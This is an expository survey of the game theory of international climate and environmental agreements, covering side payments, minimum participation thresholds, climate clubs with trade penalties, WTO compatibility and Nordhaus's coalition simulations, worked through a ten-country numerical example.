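If an agreement of four would make the world better off than an agreement of three, the first three might pay a fourth to join. This can't work among identical countries. In the ten-country example, four members get 18 between them, but each could get 6 by leaving. Keeping all four in would take 24, which is more than the 18 they could share.

Payments can enlarge a coalition when countries are very different. Suppose that closing a group of coal plants costs any country $100 million. Each of five coastal countries gains $40 million whenever any country closes its plants, and five inland countries gain nothing. Without payments, three coastal countries form a stable coalition. Each spends $100 million and gains $120 million, and if one left, the other two would no longer find closures worthwhile.

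These three would also gain by paying the inland countries to close their plants, since each closure costs $100 million and is worth $120 million to the three together. If they pay all five, eight countries close their plants instead of three, and the world's total gain rises from $300 million to $800 million. The inland countries have no reason to free ride, because they get nothing from other countries' closures. The three coastal members stay because the payments would end if any of them left.

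Harstad credits Barrett with showing in 2001 that large coalitions of very unequal countries may need such payments. The payments do not end free riding among the countries that would have to make them. In the coal example, the two coastal countries outside the agreement gain $320 million each, while the three that finance it gain about $53 million each.

Side payments can also increase emissions, as they do in work by Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider that Harstad cites. This can happen if countries delay joining in order to be paid later. Harstad adds that governments find large transfers politically difficult and rarely have the cash available.

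Without payments, inequality usually makes matters worse. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 model by Yuliya Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that benefit a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution. These countries contribute little, so adding them hardly reduces emissions further.

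### Shallow agreements with more members

Members of the basic coalition choose the cuts that are best for the group, which makes membership expensive. Michael Finus and Stefan Maus showed in 2008 that more modest terms can attract more members. In Harstad's version of the idea, each member gives the other members' interests a weight w between 0 and 1 and contributes w(m − 1)c/b. Staying in the agreement then pays

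(w − w²/2)(m − 1)² × c²/b,

and leaving pays

w(m − 1)(m − 2) × c²/b.

A member stays as long as m ≤ 1 + 2/w. This allows the usual three members when w is 1, five when w is 1/2, and all ten countries when w is 2/9.

In the largest stable agreement for each of these weights, every member contributes 2 units. The ten-member agreement therefore requires each country to contribute as much as the three-member agreement did, and is shallow only compared with what ten countries could achieve together. Each country gets 16, for a total of 160, or 40 percent of the gains from full cooperation. With a hundred countries, the same approach achieves about 4 percent, much like the separate groups of three.

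Modest terms also make it easier to hold members to their promises. In the repeated game described earlier, countries comply with the most demanding terms only if they give next year's payoff at least half as much weight as this year's. When w is 2/9, one ninth as much weight is enough.

Once all ten members had joined, they would be tempted to make the agreement stricter, since each would get 40.5 instead of 16 if they gave one another's interests full weight. But countries that expected this would stay out, so something has to keep the terms modest. Harstad thinks the negotiating procedure can do this. A government that writes its own pledge, as under the Paris Agreement, may offer a little more than it would like, to reduce the risk that others reject the deal, but less than it would accept if negotiators set everyone's targets jointly, as they did for Kyoto.

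In Harstad's model, the Paris approach does better when there are many important countries to attract and few that would take part whatever the terms. He argues that the world had moved closer to these conditions by the 2010s, because emerging economies had become more important and some of Kyoto's original members were no longer willing to accept commitments of that kind. This explanation fits the difference in membership, as 37 countries accepted binding cuts under Kyoto and 195 signed the Paris Agreement. But with only two treaties to compare, other explanations could fit equally well.

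*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where countries build up a public good over time and can join or leave at any moment. When the time available is limited, shallow agreements attract more members than deep ones and produce more welfare overall, even though they end sooner than deep ones and sooner than would be best for the world.

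### When the smallest effort or a danger point decides

In all these models, the benefit depends on the sum of what countries do, so others can make up for a country that does nothing. For some goods, which economists call weakest-link goods, the benefit depends instead on the country that does least. For example, a disease can be eradicated only if every country where it circulates stops it, because one that fails can reinfect the rest.

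Suppose that ten countries can each spend $10 million on vaccination, and that each gains $30 million if all ten do so and eradicate the disease. If nine countries vaccinate, the tenth gains a net $20 million by vaccinating and nothing by holding back, so it can't free ride. But a country that expects another not to vaccinate has no reason to spend the money either. This is therefore a coordination game in which both success and failure are equilibria. A country that would gain only $5 million from eradication won't vaccinate at its own expense, but the other nine have good reason to cover the difference.

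Large numbers of countries are still a problem, but now because the chance that they all succeed falls as more take part. If each country's vaccination campaign has a 95 percent chance of success, ten countries all succeed about 60 percent of the time, and the expected benefit of $18 million is worth the cost. Thirty countries all succeed only about 21 percent of the time, so the expected benefit falls to about $6 million and none of them would start a campaign.

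A danger point can have a similar effect on a good that depends on total effort. In 2013, Barrett argued that countries face a coordination problem instead of a Prisoners' Dilemma if they know exactly how much pollution would set off a catastrophe, and the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the cost of preventing it. Suppose that the ten countries in the example must together contribute 40 units to avert a catastrophe that would cost each of them 20. Each agrees to contribute 4 units, at a cost of 8. A country that contributed nothing would save 8 but lose 20, because the total would fall short. All ten therefore keep their promises without further punishment.

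The countries still need an agreement. If nobody else contributes, one country would have to provide all 40 units, at a cost of 800, so doing nothing is also an equilibrium. A treaty can set each country's share and give it reason to expect that the others will provide theirs. It can't get them to contribute more than 40 units in total, though full cooperation would call for 90, because the ordinary free-rider problem returns beyond the danger point. If the catastrophe would cost each country less than 8, equal shares would not be an equilibrium.

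Barrett found that coordination usually breaks down when countries don't know where the danger point is. Suppose it could be anywhere between 30 and 50 units, with every value equally likely. If one country contributes one unit less, the chance of catastrophe now rises by at most 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 1. When each country is contributing 4 units, a country that cuts its contribution by one unit saves 3.5, so it cuts back. The others do the same, and contributions fall to zero, even though all ten would be better off if they provided the full 50 units. They would keep contributing that much only if the catastrophe cost each country at least 100.

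In Barrett's model, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about where the danger point is. As long as countries know the danger point, each can compare its expected loss with the cost of its share of the effort to avoid the catastrophe, and holding back still makes the catastrophe certain. Experimenters have since tested this difference with volunteers playing for money.

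## How a minimum participation threshold works in theory

Near a known danger point, every country has a reason to contribute, because catastrophe follows if any of them holds back. Negotiators can create a similar incentive by writing a minimum participation threshold into a treaty. The treaty then binds nobody until a certain number of states have ratified it, so a country that refuses may lose the benefit of everyone else's cuts.

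### Making every country pivotal

Suppose the ten identical countries write a treaty that takes effect only if all ten ratify it. In the basic model, a country that left the coalition of ten raised its payoff from 40.5 to 72, because the other nine carried on without it. Under the threshold they can't, so a country whose nine partners have ratified gets 40.5 if it ratifies and nothing if it doesn't. It therefore ratifies. Such a country is pivotal, meaning its decision alone determines whether the agreement takes effect.

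A lower threshold works the same way but allows free riders. If the treaty needs seven countries and six have ratified, a seventh gets 18 by joining and nothing by refusing. Once seven have ratified, an eighth would get 24.5 by joining but already gets 42 as an outsider, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has exactly seven members, and every country would rather be one of the three outside it. The ten countries can form 120 different groups of seven, and the theory doesn't predict which one will ratify.

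*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) proves that membership matches the threshold when the treaty fixes each member's minimum cut in advance. Many real treaties do this, and it makes free riding worse. Suppose a treaty requires 9 units from each member, however many join. A member that leaves saves 40.5, the cost of its contribution, while the others still contribute 9 units each. Without a threshold, no country would join. With a threshold of ten, each country again chooses between a gain of 40.5 and nothing.

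The threshold also protects countries that ratify early. If only five countries were bound to contribute 9 units each, every member would pay 40.5 and get only 36 from its four partners. A threshold of six or more prevents this loss. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) presents such clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate.

### When too few countries ratify

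A country gains nothing by ratifying alone, because one ratification can't bring the treaty into force. Universal refusal is therefore also an equilibrium. In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) found the same two outcomes in a game where members of an institution must give all their money to a public good. Either exactly the required number join or the institution never starts.

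One argument is that the outcome in which too few countries join is unstable, because a country loses nothing by joining an institution that doesn't start. This argument is strongest when the treaty takes effect only if every country ratifies it, since ratifying then never leaves a country worse off than refusing. But if ratifying has even a small downside for a government, such as a fight in parliament, a country that expects the others to refuse has a reason to refuse too.

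With a threshold of seven, a country can also regret ratifying, because it may turn out to be an unneeded eighth member. Suppose the ten countries decide at the same moment and can't agree on who will stay out. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike and the treaty has some chance of taking effect, each ratifies with about 60 percent probability, so seven or more ratify only about 38 percent of the time. Each country's expected payoff is about 10.6, compared with 40.5 if all ten ratify a treaty that requires all ten.

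Real governments can see who has already ratified, which makes this kind of accident less likely. But it also gives each government a reason to wait in the hope that others will fill the seven places.

### Would the others really abandon the treaty?

The mechanism depends on a threat to let the treaty lapse, which countries may not want to carry out. Suppose nine countries have ratified a treaty that needs ten, and the last one refuses. The nine get nothing if they let the treaty lapse, but 32 each if they go ahead, either by lowering the threshold or by signing a new treaty among themselves. If the tenth country expects them to go ahead, it will refuse, because it will get 72 by staying out and only 40.5 by joining.

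The nine would then face the same problem, because if one of them dropped out, the other eight would still get 24.5 each by continuing. If countries can always lower the threshold afterwards, it has no effect, and the basic model's limit of three countries applies again.

Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, calls the threshold a fruitful extension of the basic model because it helps to explain why almost all environmental agreements have one. But he criticizes the assumption in other models that some countries are committed to cooperating however strong their incentive to free ride, because such a commitment is incompatible with a self-enforcing agreement. A commitment to stop cooperating if one country refuses is open to a similar criticism.

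In *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, Kohnz (2006) answers that little cooperation would survive a refusal anyway, because stable coalitions are so small. In the ten-country example, the nine might shrink to three, and the country that refused would then get at most 6, which would be enough to deter refusal under any threshold of five or more. This answer depends on each of the nine deciding afresh whether to cooperate, but nine governments that have already won approval at home might find it easier to go ahead together.

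The nine might also wait if they expect the tenth country to give in. As in Kováč and Schmidt's model, they prefer waiting to going ahead without it if they give next year's payoff at least 79 percent as much weight as this year's. With a threshold of seven, the six that have ratified prefer to wait at a weight of only 69 percent, because one missing country matters more to a smaller group. With a hundred countries and a threshold of a hundred, the required weight is 98 percent. A temporary agreement would again remove the pressure on the missing country.

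A threshold is more credible when a smaller agreement wouldn't be worth having. In the earlier example of twenty countries with coal plants, seven countries would gain by closing their plants together but six would lose, so a threshold of seven is credible. A threshold of twenty isn't credible, because if one country refused, the other nineteen would still gain $185 million each by going ahead.

Negotiators could also choose terms so demanding that the treaty is worthwhile only with full membership. If it requires 16 units from each of the ten identical countries, instead of the 9 that would be best for them, each gets a payoff of 16 when all ten take part. If only nine take part, each gets nothing, so they have no reason to go ahead on those terms. But the countries have given up more than half of the possible gains to make the threat of not going ahead believable, and the nine could still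 rewrite the terms. Leakage can have a similar effect while sacrificing less of the treaty's gains, because countries that expect to lose industry to the tenth gain less by going ahead without it.

A treaty can also specify a second, lower threshold in case countries miss the first. Gerber and colleagues show that this adds an equilibrium in which countries miss the first threshold and then meet the second. If the ten countries know that nine will be enough on the second attempt, any country confident of being the one left out will refuse to join on the first, hoping for 72 instead of 40.5. A country that thinks it is no more likely than the others to be left out would expect only 36 from the second attempt, so it would still prefer the first.

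### How countries choose the threshold

In the models so far, the threshold is given. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why countries that know they will be tempted to free ride would agree to constrain themselves. In their model, countries first set the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In equilibrium, they adopt a threshold that has a real effect, but some countries remain outside the coalition.

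It isn't obvious why they would settle for that. In the ten-country example, a country equally likely to occupy any position expects 40.5 from a threshold of ten, 36 from a threshold of nine and 25.2 from a threshold of seven. It would therefore vote for ten.

A lower threshold makes sense if the last few members would add little. Suppose closing a group of coal plants costs each of ten countries $100 million. Each of the first seven closures brings every country $30 million, and each further closure brings every country $5 million. If all ten take part, each gains $125 million. With a threshold of seven, members gain $110 million and outsiders $210 million, an average of $140 million. Countries that don't yet know whether they will be members or outsiders would all choose seven.

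Countries that know they will stay out can also support a threshold. Suppose three of the ten identical countries will never ratify. Without a threshold, they can expect three of the other seven to form a coalition, which would give each outsider 6. With a threshold of seven, the three outsiders get 42 each and the seven members get 18 each, so all ten are better off. This fits Carraro and colleagues' explanation of why all countries often agree on a threshold even when some do not intend to sign.

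The outcome also depends on how countries vote. According to Gerber and colleagues, countries in this model must choose the threshold unanimously, which raises the question of why they would adopt that rule. A theorist could add an earlier stage in which countries choose the voting rule, and another before that, without limit. *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements* (Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard, 2011) describes a 2006 model by Bård Harstad in which countries choose by majority vote. There may then be no stable threshold, because for any proposal a majority may prefer an alternative.

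Unequal countries have more to argue about. Wangler and colleagues also summarize a model by Weikard, Wangler and Freytag in which countries always adopt a threshold, but those with enough bargaining power remain free riders. The treaty then falls short of the full membership that would be best for the world. In the ten-country example, a country that convinces the others in advance that it will never ratify can lead them to set the threshold at nine, which gives the nine members 32 each and the free rider 72.

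A country that couldn't make such a claim believable would be better off if the treaty needed every country to join. Consistent with this, *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), a worldwide survey of delegates to climate negotiations, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large minimum memberships.

### When nobody knows who will be willing

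If the treaty needs every country, one unwilling government can stop it. Suppose each of the ten identical countries has a 10 percent chance of being unable to ratify, perhaps because its legislature will refuse. All ten can then ratify only about 35 percent of the time, and the expected total for the ten countries is 141 instead of 405. With a threshold of eight, enough countries can ratify 93 percent of the time. The expected total is then 286 even if no more than eight ever join, assuming the countries can agree on who joins. Thresholds of seven and nine both give lower expected totals.

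Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a Good Atmosphere*, simulated ratification by countries that gain different amounts from a treaty. The best threshold was fairly robust to changes in circumstances. According to Kohnz, the best threshold as a share of all countries changed little with the number of countries or with costs, but depended on how the benefits were distributed among countries.

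Black and colleagues also found that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects, contrary to the usual result. One possible reason is that the share of willing countries is easier to predict in a large group. If each country has a 90 percent chance of being able to ratify, the chance that at least 80 out of 100 can do so is more than 99 percent, compared with 93 percent for at least 8 out of 10.

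Kohnz studied a simpler case in which each country either emits or doesn't, and its benefit from emitting is either low or high. Each country knows its own benefit but not the others'. If even the high benefit is smaller than the total harm a country's emissions do to the world, the best threshold usually requires every country to ratify. If the high benefit exceeds that harm, countries with the high benefit will never ratify, and the best threshold is the lowest one at which the others still will.

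For example, suppose that each of ten countries harms every country by 1 if it emits. Emitting is worth 4 to some countries and 12 to others, and each country thinks any other is equally likely to be either kind. With a threshold of six, a low-benefit country that ratifies has a 25 percent chance of being pivotal, which would leave it better off by 2. But it also has a 25 percent chance of joining at least six others, which would leave it worse off by 3, so it refuses to ratify.

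With a threshold of seven, its chance of being pivotal falls to 16 percent, but the gain rises to 3. Its chance of joining unnecessarily falls to 9 percent, and the loss is still 3, so it ratifies. Seven is therefore the best threshold, though seven or more countries will have the low benefit only 17 percent of the time. Kohnz found that the expected total payoff is lower when countries whose benefits differ in this way ratify one after another. Countries can learn from earlier decisions how many others are willing, so some that would otherwise have ratified hold back.

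### Counting countries, weighing shares or naming states

A threshold can require a minimum number of countries, a minimum share of the activity that the treaty restricts, or particular states. Suppose country A produces 40 percent of emissions, country B produces 20 percent, and eight small countries produce 5 percent each.

| Countries that must ratify | Smallest group that could start the treaty | Who could block it |
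|---|---|---|
| Any seven | Any seven countries, with as little as 35 percent of emissions | Any four countries |
| Countries with 55 percent of emissions | A and B, with 60 percent of emissions | A with B or any two small countries; B with any six small countries |
| A, B and any three others | A, B and three small countries, with 75 percent of emissions | A alone; B alone; any six small countries |

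A threshold that counts countries gives a small state as much influence as a large one. No single country can block a treaty that needs seven of the ten to join, but the treaty could take effect while most emissions come from countries outside it. If the polluting activity can easily move to those countries, members might lose industry and achieve little.

A threshold based on shares of emissions makes large emitters pivotal more often, so they have less room to free ride. It can also give a country a veto it wouldn't otherwise have. If A refuses to join, the treaty can't reach 55 percent without B, because the eight small countries together have only 40 percent of emissions. If the threshold were above 60 percent, A could block the treaty alone. Kyoto's combination of a number and a share ruled out both a treaty among a few large emitters and one among many small ones.

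If a treaty names the states that must ratify it before it takes effect, those states can't compete to be among the ones that stay out. The convention on whaling, for example, needed six ratifications, including those of five named countries, according to Kohnz. But naming a state also gives it a veto, which it keeps even if a new government that opposes the treaty comes to power.

A threshold can also apply to the countries that pay for others' cuts, as in Li, Fujita and Zhang (2024), *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule*. In the earlier example, three coastal countries paid five inland ones to close their coal plants, and the other two coastal countries paid nothing. Suppose instead that payments and closures happen only if all five coastal countries take part. All ten countries then close their plants, and each coastal country gains $200 million.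 This threshold has the same credibility problem, because three coastal countries would still gain by going ahead without the other two.

A country with a veto can demand something in return for ratifying. Suppose that nine of the ten identical countries have ratified a treaty that needs all ten. If they can't go ahead without the last country, its ratification is worth 40.5 to each of them, so it could demand up to 364.5 in total. If they can go ahead, its participation is worth only 8.5 to each of them, or 76.5 in total. A more believable threat to abandon the treaty makes free riding less attractive, but it also increases how much the last country can demand for joining.

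## How penalties on outsiders work in theory

A minimum participation threshold relies on a threat that would also hurt countries that have already ratified the treaty. With a penalty on outsiders, members keep their agreement and try to make staying out more expensive.

### Tying a public good to a club

Members of a climate treaty can't keep outsiders from enjoying a cooler climate, but they can withhold other benefits, such as easy access to their markets. Economists have studied benefits of this kind since James Buchanan's 1965 article on the theory of clubs. Members of a golf club, for example, share the cost of a course and keep out people who haven't paid.

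*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) lists four conditions for a successful club. The members must have something worth sharing, and each member must gain more from sharing it than it pays in dues. They must be able to exclude or penalize outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves, and none of them may want to leave. Nordhaus counts military alliances and the world trading system as successful clubs. Tying a climate treaty to trade is meant to give it the same strength.

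According to Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane*, Barrett showed in a 1997 model that a ban on trade with outsiders, combined with a minimum participation threshold, may help identical countries sustain full cooperation. In Nordhaus's climate club, each member commits to a minimum price per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, using a tax, tradable permits or both. Members put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

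Nordhaus calls this tariff an external penalty because it comes from a different game, trade, in which countries have a lot to lose. An internal penalty uses only the moves available in the climate game, such as the small cutbacks in abatement that the other nine countries make when one of the ten leaves the grand coalition.

### A penalty in the ten-country example

Suppose that each member imposes a loss of p on every outsider, in the same units of c²/b as before, at no cost to itself. Staying in a coalition of m countries still pays (m − 1)²/2. A country that leaves still gets (m − 1)(m − 2) from the others' contributions, but each of the m − 1 remaining members now makes it lose p. It stays if

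(m − 1)²/2 ≥ (m − 1)(m − 2) − p(m − 1).

Dividing both sides by m − 1 gives (m − 1)/2 ≥ m − 2 − p, and rearranging gives

m ≤ 3 + 2p.

Without a penalty, the largest stable coalition has three members. A penalty of 1 from each member raises that limit to five, and a penalty of 3.5 raises it to ten. A country that left the coalition of all ten would gain 72 from the others' cuts and lose 31.5 to the nine remaining members' tariffs. That leaves it with 40.5, exactly what it gets by staying. Since no country leaves, the members never impose the tariffs, and the ten countries together gain 405.

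The penalty has to be large compared with what a country gains from full cooperation. In this illustrative example, the 31.5 that deters a country from leaving is 78 percent of that gain. With a hundred countries, the share would be 98 percent.

In the basic model, the harm from emissions and the cost of cutting them didn't affect the coalition's size. They matter here because a tariff doesn't do more damage when emissions are more harmful. If the harm from each tonne doubles, c²/b rises fourfold, so the tariffs must do four times as much damage in dollars to keep all ten countries in. Cheaper cuts also raise the required penalty, because members then agree to cut more.

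Nordhaus describes the same difficulty. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would have to raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 to join. If the tonne does $100 of damage, the country would have to go from $10 to $100. Joining then costs far more, while the tariff for staying out costs the same as before. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2018) summarizes Nordhaus's results as showing that linking trade to climate may bring full cooperation, partial cooperation or no improvement, depending on the damage and the tariff.

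### Critical mass

An outsider loses more as the club grows, because more countries tax its exports. If each member imposes a penalty of 3.5, an outsider loses 7 when the club has two members and 31.5 when it has nine. In the calculation above, a club could still start with two countries and grow one at a time to ten, because members of a small club also have to contribute little. A third country, for example, would have to contribute only 2 units.

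Nordhaus's club fixes the carbon price before anyone joins, so a small club requires as much of each member as a large one. In the earlier version of the ten-country treaty that requires 9 units from each member, joining costs a country 40.5 regardless of how many others have joined. If each member imposes a penalty of 6 on every outsider, a country will stay out when there are six members, because the penalties total only 36, but join when there are seven, because they would total 42.

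A club of eight will therefore keep its members and attract the last two countries, while a club of six will lose its members. This tipping point is the club's critical mass. Barrett notes that trade sanctions can turn the decision to join into something like a coordination game. If no country expects the others to join, the club never forms.

Demanding terms can make it harder for penalties to draw countries into a club. In Nordhaus's simulations, so few countries accepted the highest carbon price that the club's tariffs posed little threat to outsiders. At medium tariff rates, that target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a less ambitious one did.

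### Uniform tariffs and carbon border charges

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, distinguishes two reasons for restricting trade with outsiders. One is to stop leakage. A carbon border charge does this by making a foreign steelmaker pay the same carbon price as a domestic one on steel sold in the domestic market. The other reason is to deter countries from staying out, which is the purpose of Nordhaus's uniform tariff.

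A uniform tariff usually gives outsiders a stronger incentive to join than a border carbon charge does, because it applies to the full value of everything they sell to the club. Imagine a country that emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, including 20 million from making the $200 billion of goods it exports to the club. Joining would cost it $4 billion a year. At a carbon price of $50 a tonne, a border charge on its exports comes to $1 billion, so it would rather pay than join. It could also reduce the charge by cleaning up only the factories that export. A uniform tariff of 5 percent comes to $10 billion. Even if buyers in the club bear half of that, the country loses $5 billion by staying out, which is more than joining would cost.

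Nordhaus gives the example of American coal-fired power stations, a major source of emissions. The United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a border charge would hardly affect these stations. He justifies taxing unrelated goods by arguing that outsiders harm other countries through all their emissions, including those from goods and services they do not export.

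Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, estimate that the best possible border charges would achieve only 3.4 percent of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing could. Border charges may still make governments more willing to join a treaty by reducing their worry about losing industry. But the charges are difficult to calculate because, as Barrett points out, two identical products from the same country can have very different carbon footprints, depending on how the factories' electricity was generated.

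A uniform tariff is much simpler, but it applies equally to a country that almost meets the club's carbon price and one that has no climate policy. Nordhaus wants this sharp line between members and outsiders because it gives countries two clear choices. The drawback is that a country that has decided to stay out gets no reward for partly meeting the club's requirements.

### Whether members would impose the penalty

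A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the country that made it, but Nordhaus argues that a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it. When a large country taxes imports, it buys less, so foreign sellers lower their prices. The country also loses some worthwhile trade, but at low tariff rates the gain from cheaper imports is larger.

Suppose that a tariff of t percent saves a country $4t million through lower import prices and costs it $t²/2 million in lost trade. The country gains most from a tariff of 4 percent, which leaves it $8 million better off. At 8 percent it breaks even, and at 12 percent it loses $24 million. It would willingly carry out a threat to impose 4 percent, but an outsider might doubt a threat to impose 12 percent. This limits how large a credible penalty can be, although fear of leakage can raise the limit. The penalty needed to keep the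 club together, however, rises with the cost of membership.

A credible threat can work without anyone carrying it out. Barrett recounts that in 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, because the United States had kept steel tariffs that broke world trade rules. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

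Barrett also warns that countries may weaken a treaty's requirements once it includes penalties, so that nobody has to impose the penalties. In the ten-country example, weaker requirements could be worthwhile. If members give one another's interests half weight, as in the shallow agreements described earlier, a penalty of about 0.6 from each member is enough to keep all ten countries in the treaty, instead of 3.5. They would still achieve 75 percent of the gains from full cooperation.

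### Retaliation and rival blocs

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs. Hagen and Schneider drop this assumption in a model with the same cost and benefit formulas as the ten-country example. Suppose that every member and every outsider impose tariffs on each other, and that each tariff costs its target 3.5 and doesn't benefit the country that imposes it. The table shows how much a member gains by staying rather than leaving. If the number is negative, the member leaves.

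| Members | No tariffs | Tariffs on outsiders | Tariffs and retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | −24 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | −17.5 |
| 5 | −4 | 10 | −7.5 |
| 6 | −7.5 | 10 | −4 |
| 7 | −12 | 9 | −1.5 |
| 8 | −17.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | −24 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −31.5 | 0 | 0 |

With retaliation, the club needs at least eight members. Even the coalition of three, which was stable without tariffs, is no longer stable, because each member faces tariffs from seven outsiders but would face tariffs from only the two remaining members if it left.

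Hagen and Schneider prove that tariffs with retaliation make membership less attractive in any club smaller than (N + 1)/2, where N is the number of countries, and more attractive in any larger club. With ten countries, the threshold is 5.5. Tariffs of 7.5 could make a club of six stable, but no tariff could do so for a club of five, because each member would face tariffs from five outsiders and could leave to face tariffs from only four members. Having no club is always stable.

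A minimum participation threshold can help. If the treaty and its tariffs start only when eight countries have ratified, no country faces retaliation as a member of a small club. The eighth country to ratify gets 17.5 instead of nothing, and the last two then have no reason to stay out. The threat to withhold the tariffs if fewer than eight ratify is also believable, because a club of seven that imposed them wouldn't last.

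Outsiders might also form a rival bloc and trade more with one another, which would make exclusion from the club less costly. Nordhaus's model allows only one club, partly because fifteen regions can be divided into groups in too many ways to compute. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) found that the effect of a threatened trade embargo depends on how much countries differ. In their model, which has two kinds of country, the threat could secure full participation, but it could also be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

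Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, proposes asking less of outsiders so that they have less reason to retaliate. A few large economies form a first tier and set their own carbon prices. They threaten tariffs on any other country whose carbon price is below a fixed fraction of the first tier's average. They set the fraction low enough to avoid a trade war. The first-tier countries also have a reason to raise their own prices, because each increase raises the price elsewhere.

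Suppose three of the ten identical countries lead, and each of the other seven must contribute 40 percent as much as a leader does. The leaders do best by contributing 4.8 units each, instead of 2, and the followers contribute 1.92 each. The total gain rises from 48 to about 203, half of what full cooperation would bring. Matching leaves each follower only about 1.8 worse off, so a penalty of just over 0.6 from each leader is enough to make followers comply.

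But each leader gets 11.5 and each follower 24.1, so every country would rather follow. Unequal countries may find it easier to decide who leads. Iverson finds that the United States and the European Union would gain by leading, although second-tier countries would gain the most.

### Trade law and fairness

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to limit their tariffs and, with some exceptions, not to discriminate among one another's goods. A club's tariff on outsiders would break both promises unless an exception covered it. Nordhaus thinks it unwise to fit the uniform tariff into existing trade law and proposes amending the law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. But a ban on retaliation would face the same enforcement problem as the climate treaty, because a country willing to start a trade war might ignore the ban.

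*A WTO compatible climate club that solves the free-rider problem* (Tarr, 2024) argues that earlier proposals failed to win policymakers' support because they didn't comply with WTO rules. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (Mavroidis and Tarr, 2026) presents Tarr's updated design. It rejects Nordhaus's proposed amendments to WTO rules as impractical, since the two amendments that WTO members have adopted took about twenty years to become law.

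Members of Tarr's club commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with goals every five years, and choose their own policies. They put high tariffs on outsiders' carbon-intensive goods and a surcharge of up to 10 percent on outsiders' other goods, except products that help the environment. Members that miss their goals also face rising tariffs. Some developing countries have until 2055, and those with low emissions per person can receive money from a fund.

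The legal case relies mainly on Article XX(g) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a country take measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if it also restricts its own producers or consumers. Mavroidis and Tarr cite a palm oil dispute between Indonesia and the European Union, in which a WTO panel accepted that limits on greenhouse gas emissions can count as conservation. Any discrimination must also be reasonably connected to the goal. The club lets countries reach that goal in different ways, following a ruling on American restrictions on shrimp imports.

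Mavroidis and Tarr think a WTO panel would uphold the club, but they acknowledge it raises unsettled legal questions. The tariffs on carbon-intensive goods have the clearest connection to emissions. The surcharge is harder to defend because it also applies to goods that cause little pollution, although this wide reach makes it a strong incentive to join.

A lawful penalty can still be unfair. Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, not against every country that stays out. In the earlier coal example, the five inland countries gain nothing when any country closes its plants. A large enough tariff could force them to close theirs at a cost of $100 million each, leaving them worse off than with no treaty. Barrett therefore thinks penalties often need to come with payments, and Tarr's fund partly serves this purpose.

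Even a lawful club would need enough members from the start. Mavroidis and Tarr want to begin with a "coalition of the willing" and expect staying out to become more costly as others join. But if outsiders retaliate as in the ten-country example, even seven willing countries would be too few. Mavroidis and Tarr acknowledge that success may depend on the United States joining, or at least not taking countermeasures.

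## Simulations of climate clubs

The ten-country example shows how penalties can hold a club together. To estimate how high a tariff it would take to bring in India or the United States, economists use simulations fitted to data on real economies. For any list of members, carbon price and tariff, these models calculate each country's income after climate damage. A computer can then search for a list of members that no country would gain by leaving or joining.

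The models value damage using the social cost of carbon, which is the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does worldwide.

### Fifteen regions and forty-four clubs

Nordhaus divided the world of 2011 into fifteen regions, some of them single countries, such as China and India, and others groups of countries, such as Latin America. He estimates that if all countries acted alone, the average carbon price would be about 12 percent of the price that would be best for the world. In the ten-country example, countries acting alone make 10 percent of the ideal cuts. Nordhaus's figure is slightly higher because a few large economies suffer a bigger share of the damage from their own emissions.

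He tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per tonne) with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 percent. He stopped at 10 percent because he thought higher tariffs would seriously burden the trading system. In each test he set the club's carbon price equal to the social cost of carbon, so members had to meet the price that would be best for the world.

Fifteen regions can form 32,768 coalitions, and comparing each with all the others would take about a billion steps. The search therefore started with one coalition, picked a random group of regions and switched each from member to outsider or the reverse. If every region in the group gained, the new coalition replaced the old one. The search ended when no switch succeeded or when the same coalitions kept recurring. This test is stricter than internal and external stability because it allows several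 regions to join or leave together.

One of his examples shows how the tariff changes a country's decision. In it, the carbon price is $25 and every high-income country except the United States has joined. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining.

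Most of this change comes from the tariffs that the United States, as a member, would impose on the countries still outside, not from avoiding the penalty. It would gain $36.7 billion a year from those tariffs. Without that gain, it would still be better off joining, but by $7.4 billion instead of $44.1 billion.

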